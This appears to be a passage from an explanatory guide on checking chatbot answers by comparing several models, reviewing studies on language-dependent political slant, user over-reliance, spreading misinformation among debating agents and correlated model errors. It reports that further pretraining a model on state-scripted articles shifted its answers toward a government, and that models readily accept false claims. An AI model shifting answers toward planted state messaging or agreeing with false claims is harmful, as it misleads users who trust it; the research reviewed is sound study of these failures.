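|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS asked each question once in each language, used Claude to grade the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have altered their behavior. On one topic, other countries' policies toward Taiwan, all four models often failed even in English, with failure rates from 42% for GLM-5 to 86% for Qwen. Adding more Chinese models would have helped little on that topic.

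Researchers have also found that changing the prompt language often changes the answer. Alali and colleagues found that, on disputes between countries with different languages, models switched sides between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) reports that models generally favored democratic leaders but viewed authoritarian ones more favorably in Mandarin. Bladon and Bent found that Mistral's chat model favored France only when prompted in French.

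Asking a question in another language can also bring government messaging into the answer. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

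The researchers trace this difference partly to state media. In a large public collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents closely matched articles that the state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. After further pretraining on just 6,400 scripted articles, a small Llama model answered in Chinese more favorably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Across 37 other countries, commercial models also tended to portray a government more favorably in the local language, relative to English, if the country's press was less free. A user who switches languages may therefore mistake a government's position for local opinion.

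Models can also share a political lean that persists when the test language changes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on the Political Compass in three languages. The scores changed, but 14 of the 15 results stayed on the libertarian side.

Asking each model for the strongest case on both sides has had less direct testing. Paired prompts from Anthropic and from Phan and colleagues show that such requests can reveal when a model helps one side more than the other. This works even if every model leans the same way, because the user compares two answers from the same model. Alali and colleagues supplied brief arguments for both sides but did not ask the models to develop either case. None of these studies measured whether reading both cases helps users notice slant or missing arguments. If the training text contains few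 good arguments for one side, every model may present a weak case for it, and a user who doesn't know the subject could conclude that the position itself is weak.

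## How should a user check an answer?

Comparing answers takes effort, and many people accept the first one they get. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 chatbot users in the United States and Britain, reports that 35.5% rarely or never check answers that sound confident, though almost 90% felt that checking was their own responsibility. F-Secure sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in worries about chatbots. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* reports that most of the chatbot users it surveyed use more than one. But those users were unusually keen on technology, and they may use different chatbots for different tasks without comparing answers.

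In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. Checking was mostly habitual, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants were not measurably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and they agreed with wrong answers more often when it used emojis and friendly phrases. A user therefore has good reason to decide beforehand which answers to check, instead of waiting for one to look suspicious.

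The contents of an answer also affect how much people rely on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

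*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of this kind. It suggests that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, but the review lists only six as examining whether people checked it.

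People may also adjust too little to the errors they see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it succeed nine times bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen it succeed five times bid 21 cents, only about a fifth less.

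### How people respond to several answers

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people either one GPT-4 answer to a question or ten at once. They found no significant differences in trust from the questionnaires, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, some participants said that similar answers made the model seem reliable. One took the differences between answers as a sign that the model knew a lot.

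A larger experiment suggests that people can give agreement too much weight. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them saw overall advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw two separate judgments by the same model, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether these judgments agreed or not. Agreement therefore gave participants no information, but it still changed their decisions:

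| | Overall advice only | Separate judgments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Judgments agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Judgments disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Judgments disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the judgments agreed, they followed the advice more often and caught fewer of its mistakes. Visible disagreement made almost no difference. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the others because they come from only eight cars in each group. Unlike the agreement in this experiment, agreement between models from different companies carries some information, but a user may still trust it too much. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the AI's advice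 even when that advice was right.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisors. Each advisor was a simple prediction program that was right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Participants made a prediction, saw the advice and could then change their minds. When they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, they were right 73.7% of the time with three advisors and 70.6% with one. Three advisors also helped with predictions about speed dating, but did not significantly help with predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend. Five advisors did not do significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

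Unanimous advice strongly influenced participants, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task with three advisors, participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the advisors were unanimous, and 46% of the time when one dissented. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against unanimous wrong advice, compared with 60% when one advisor dissented. A single dissenter therefore prevented some mistakes but also led people to ignore some good advice.

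### Products that query several models

Tsuchiya and Baba describe TeamAI, a product that sends the same prompt to several language models and displays their answers side by side, for tasks such as writing and coding. The user doesn't have to copy the question into each chatbot, but still has to compare the answers and check the sources.

Before relying on a product that queries several models, a user should find out which ones, because two versions of one company's model may be a weaker check than models from two companies. If the product merges the answers into one, it also needs to show where they differed so that the user can tell which claims to look up.

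### Ask each model separately

None of these experiments had people follow a complete procedure for comparing chatbots, so the steps below rest on separate pieces of evidence, much of it from tests of models without human users.

The user should ask each model in a new conversation, with the same wording, and should not show it another model's answer. An experiment in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how an error can spread when models see one another's answers. Three agents, all running GLM-4.7-Flash, debated questions from a test of moral judgment. They answered 87.7% of 114 questions correctly. When the researchers gave one agent a false fact, the group's accuracy fell to 71.9%. When they gave one agent a true passage on the same subject instead, accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so the falsehood caused most of the drop.

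Earlier messages from the user can also mislead a model. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes a test of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in long conversations that contained repeated false statements. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, and all seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. These models are now old and newer ones may resist better, but starting a new conversation takes little effort. If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the user can also switch off that memory, which shifted ChatGPT's answers about the election slightly toward each user's own party.

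Two or three models are usually enough. Tsuchiya and Baba found no further benefit from five advisors, and because models' errors are correlated, each additional model adds less information than the one before.

### Ask an open question

One question Yazan and colleagues used was which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, and a common wrong answer is Asian elephants. A user who asks "Were Asian elephants the first?" suggests the wrong answer to every model. Asking "Which animals were first?" avoids this, and two models that are both wrong may then name different animals.

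Gorbett and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this step. The models they tested accepted claims as true too often. At the usual threshold for a "yes", both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. When they adjusted the threshold so that the models accepted fewer claims, the share fell to 13.3%. They did not test open questions, but an open question contains no claim for a model to accept.

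Open questions may also be harder, as Chen found with science questions. A user who needs a yes or no can ask for the underlying fact instead. For example, "When does this permit expire?" is better than "Is this permit still valid?" because the user can compare the dates and work out the answer.

### Compare the answers claim by claim

A long answer may be mostly right but wrong on the point that matters, so the user should pick out the claims that a decision depends on, such as dates, amounts and legal conditions, and compare each of them across the models. A user who compares only the conclusions would miss cases where two answers recommend the same thing for incompatible reasons.

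A puzzle from the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues shows why the reasons matter. The task is to work out which of three people from different families has an elder brother. Keira is an oldest child with a brother, Clarissa is a youngest child with a brother, and Olive is a youngest child with a sister. The answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten GPT-4 answers, eight began by naming Keira, but five of those eight went on to state that her brother must be younger than she is. A user who only counted the opening sentences would have chosen Keira and missed the contradiction.

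There is little evidence on whether comparing claims in this way helps people find errors. Swoopes and colleagues tested a display that highlighted similar passages in the same color, but their small study found no significant differences. The experiment with Theta shows only that people relied less on wrong answers that contradicted themselves.

### Treat disagreement as a reason to investigate

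When models disagree about a claim, the user should first check that the models interpreted the question the same way, then look for a source that can settle it. A narrow majority is not enough to settle it. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of five, advice that split four to one made participants more accurate on all three tasks, but advice that split three to two did not significantly help on any of them.

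It helps to set a rule beforehand, such as looking up any sum of money on which the systems disagree. Participants in the car experiment saw that the judgments conflicted and mostly carried on as before. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have known what the conflict meant. Nobody told them to treat it as a warning, so the experiment does not show how people with such a rule would behave.

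The same rule can keep a user from dismissing a whole answer because of one mistake. A wrong date is a reason to check the other dates, but it does not mean every other claim is false.

### Open the source even when the models agree

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can still be wrong on about 5% of the yes/no answers they agree on. Only something outside the models, such as a document, a measurement or a test, can expose those errors. For claims that matter, the user should open the cited source and check that the relevant passage supports the claim. The user should also check the source's date and whether it is the original or a retelling.

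People seldom open the links a chatbot gives them. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. A link also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, since Fan and colleagues found that even models that search the web often cite sources that do not support their claims.

Checking the model's answer first and then working independently may also help. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) compared how people behaved when a model's answers contained planted errors. Those who adopted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the model's answer. Those who adopted many kept going back to the model's answers. This is a correlation, so adopting the careful users' habits might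 not make other people as accurate.

### When models have read the same page

Chatbots that search the web can share an error even if their training has nothing in common. Given the same question, they may send similar queries to a search engine, find the same page and repeat its mistake. For example, a second chatbot that found the industry page on merchant mariners could easily have given the same figure for India as the first.

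*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) distinguishes between agents that agree because they have seen the same evidence and those that agree because they have copied one another. Asking chatbots in separate conversations prevents copying, but they may still rely on the same evidence. If every chatbot relies on a page that is wrong on 4% of a user's questions, all of them will be wrong on at least that 4%, no matter how many chatbots the user asks.

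In the experiment with debating agents, accuracy fell to 55.3% when all three agents received the false fact, compared with 71.9% when only one did. The researchers planted falsehoods in every debate, so these figures do not show how often agents share a falsehood on the web. A shared source can also help, as the radiology report did in the experiment by Farajiamiri and colleagues, even if it makes some errors more alike.

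A user can check whether chatbots relied on the same source by comparing their links. If three chatbots cite the same page, their agreement about its contents mainly shows that they read it the same way. Different links are better, but they may lead to news sites that all repeat one press release, so the user should trace each claim back to where it first appeared. The user can also ask one model with web search switched off. Its answer can't come from a page it has just found, but it may be out of date or contain the same error, learned in training.

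### The test with opposite claims

A user can sometimes prove that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The user should present the claims in separate conversations so that the model does not adjust its second answer to match its first.

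The test also works when two models agree. If each model accepts both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, which comparing their answers would not reveal. The contradiction does not show which claim is false, so the user still has to look that up. The test also requires that exactly one of the two claims be true. If x and y could be equal, for example, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" might both be false, and a model that rejected both could be right.

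The test can't detect an error when a model's answers are consistent with each other. A model that has the order of the two numbers backwards will accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Both answers are wrong, but they don't contradict each other. Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the test exposes the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the test can't prove that they share an error.

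Gorbett and colleagues found that the test exposed 71% to 98% of false agreements in the models' yes/no answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, and when the researchers corrected for that, the test exposed 30% to 78%. On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove errors in only 2% to 11%.

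The test therefore works worst on models that answer consistently, including those that have learned a popular misconception. A model trained on many pages that say elephants were first will probably accept that elephants came before dolphins and reject the opposite. Passing the test is thus weak evidence that an answer is right, although a contradiction is good evidence of an error.

### What each method costs and catches

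Suppose a user has 1,000 yes/no questions, and that an ordinary model gets 100 of them wrong. The user looks up every question on which two answers differ, and each lookup gives the right answer. With the error correlations from *LLMs as a Jury* (0.68 for repeated answers from one model and 0.47 for models from different companies), the earlier formula gives:

| Method | Questions to look up | Errors found | Errors left |
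|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model, no check | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The same model asked twice | 58 | 29 | 71 |
| Two ordinary models from different companies | 95 | 48 | 52 |
| A stronger model alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The stronger model checked against an ordinary one | 79 | 14 | 36 |
| Reading a source for every answer | 1,000 | Up to 100 | 0 at best |

The stronger model in the table makes half as many errors as the ordinary one. Using it alone leaves about as many errors as comparing two ordinary models, and the user doesn't have to look anything up. Someone who knows which model is best on a subject should therefore start with that one. But the best model can differ from task to task, as it did in Kohli's experiments, and with only one model, the user has no indication of which 50 answers are wrong.

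Asking the same model twice takes as much effort as asking two models once each, and it finds fewer errors. It is still useful if the user has access to only one model. Asking more times would find more errors, but not those the model repeats almost every time.

Reading sources finds the most errors but takes the most time. If each lookup takes five minutes, 1,000 lookups take about 83 hours, while looking up only the 95 disagreements between two ordinary models takes about eight. The user finds about six errors an hour by looking up disagreements, compared with 1.2 by checking everything, so cross-checking is a good way to choose what to look up when time is limited. But half of the errors never appear as disagreements, which makes cross-checking a poor substitute for reading sources when a single error would do serious harm, as in a court filing or a decision about medication.

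These figures depend on the assumed correlations, which vary between tasks. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two probes exposed on average 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, slightly below the 48% given here for two ordinary models. A lookup can also fail because the source is wrong or the user misreads it. On open questions, cross-checking would find more errors but leave the user more disagreements to look up.

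### A worked example

Suppose a user wants to know whether checking a chatbot's answer with another AI system makes people more accurate. The user asks three chatbots with web search, each in a new conversation: "What does research show about people who check a chatbot's answer with another AI system?" All three cite *The Decision to Verify*, a study by Yazan and colleagues. The user compares the chatbots' main claims. The chatbots' answers are invented for this example, but the last column gives the study's reported findings.

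| Claim | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | The study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 199 | 231 | 199 | 231 at first, 199 after exclusions |
| People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, overall |
| Other AI sources helped people catch the chatbot's mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No significant effect |

The chatbots' answers differ only in the number of participants, and the user can quickly settle this by opening the study. The researchers collected data from 231 people and excluded 32 for reasons such as failed attention checks. A majority vote would have given the user the right number for the analysis, but not explained where the other figure came from.

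The more serious error is in the last row, where all three chatbots agree. They have read the same study, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. According to the summary at the top of the paper, consulting additional AI sources "predicts higher accuracy", which a reader could easily take to mean that such sources help people catch mistakes. The test with opposite claims might not expose the error, because a chatbot that has misread the summary this way can still answer both claims consistently.

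The user has to read as far as the results to find the error. Yazan and colleagues separated the questions the first chatbot got right from those it got wrong. People who opened more AI sources were significantly more likely to choose the correct answer when the first chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, the link was weaker and could easily have been due to chance. Visits to ordinary websites made no significant difference in either case.

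People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate overall, but the study can't show that the sources caused the improvement, because participants chose for themselves whether to consult them. It also didn't show that consulting other sources helped people catch the first chatbot's mistakes, though it could have missed a small benefit.
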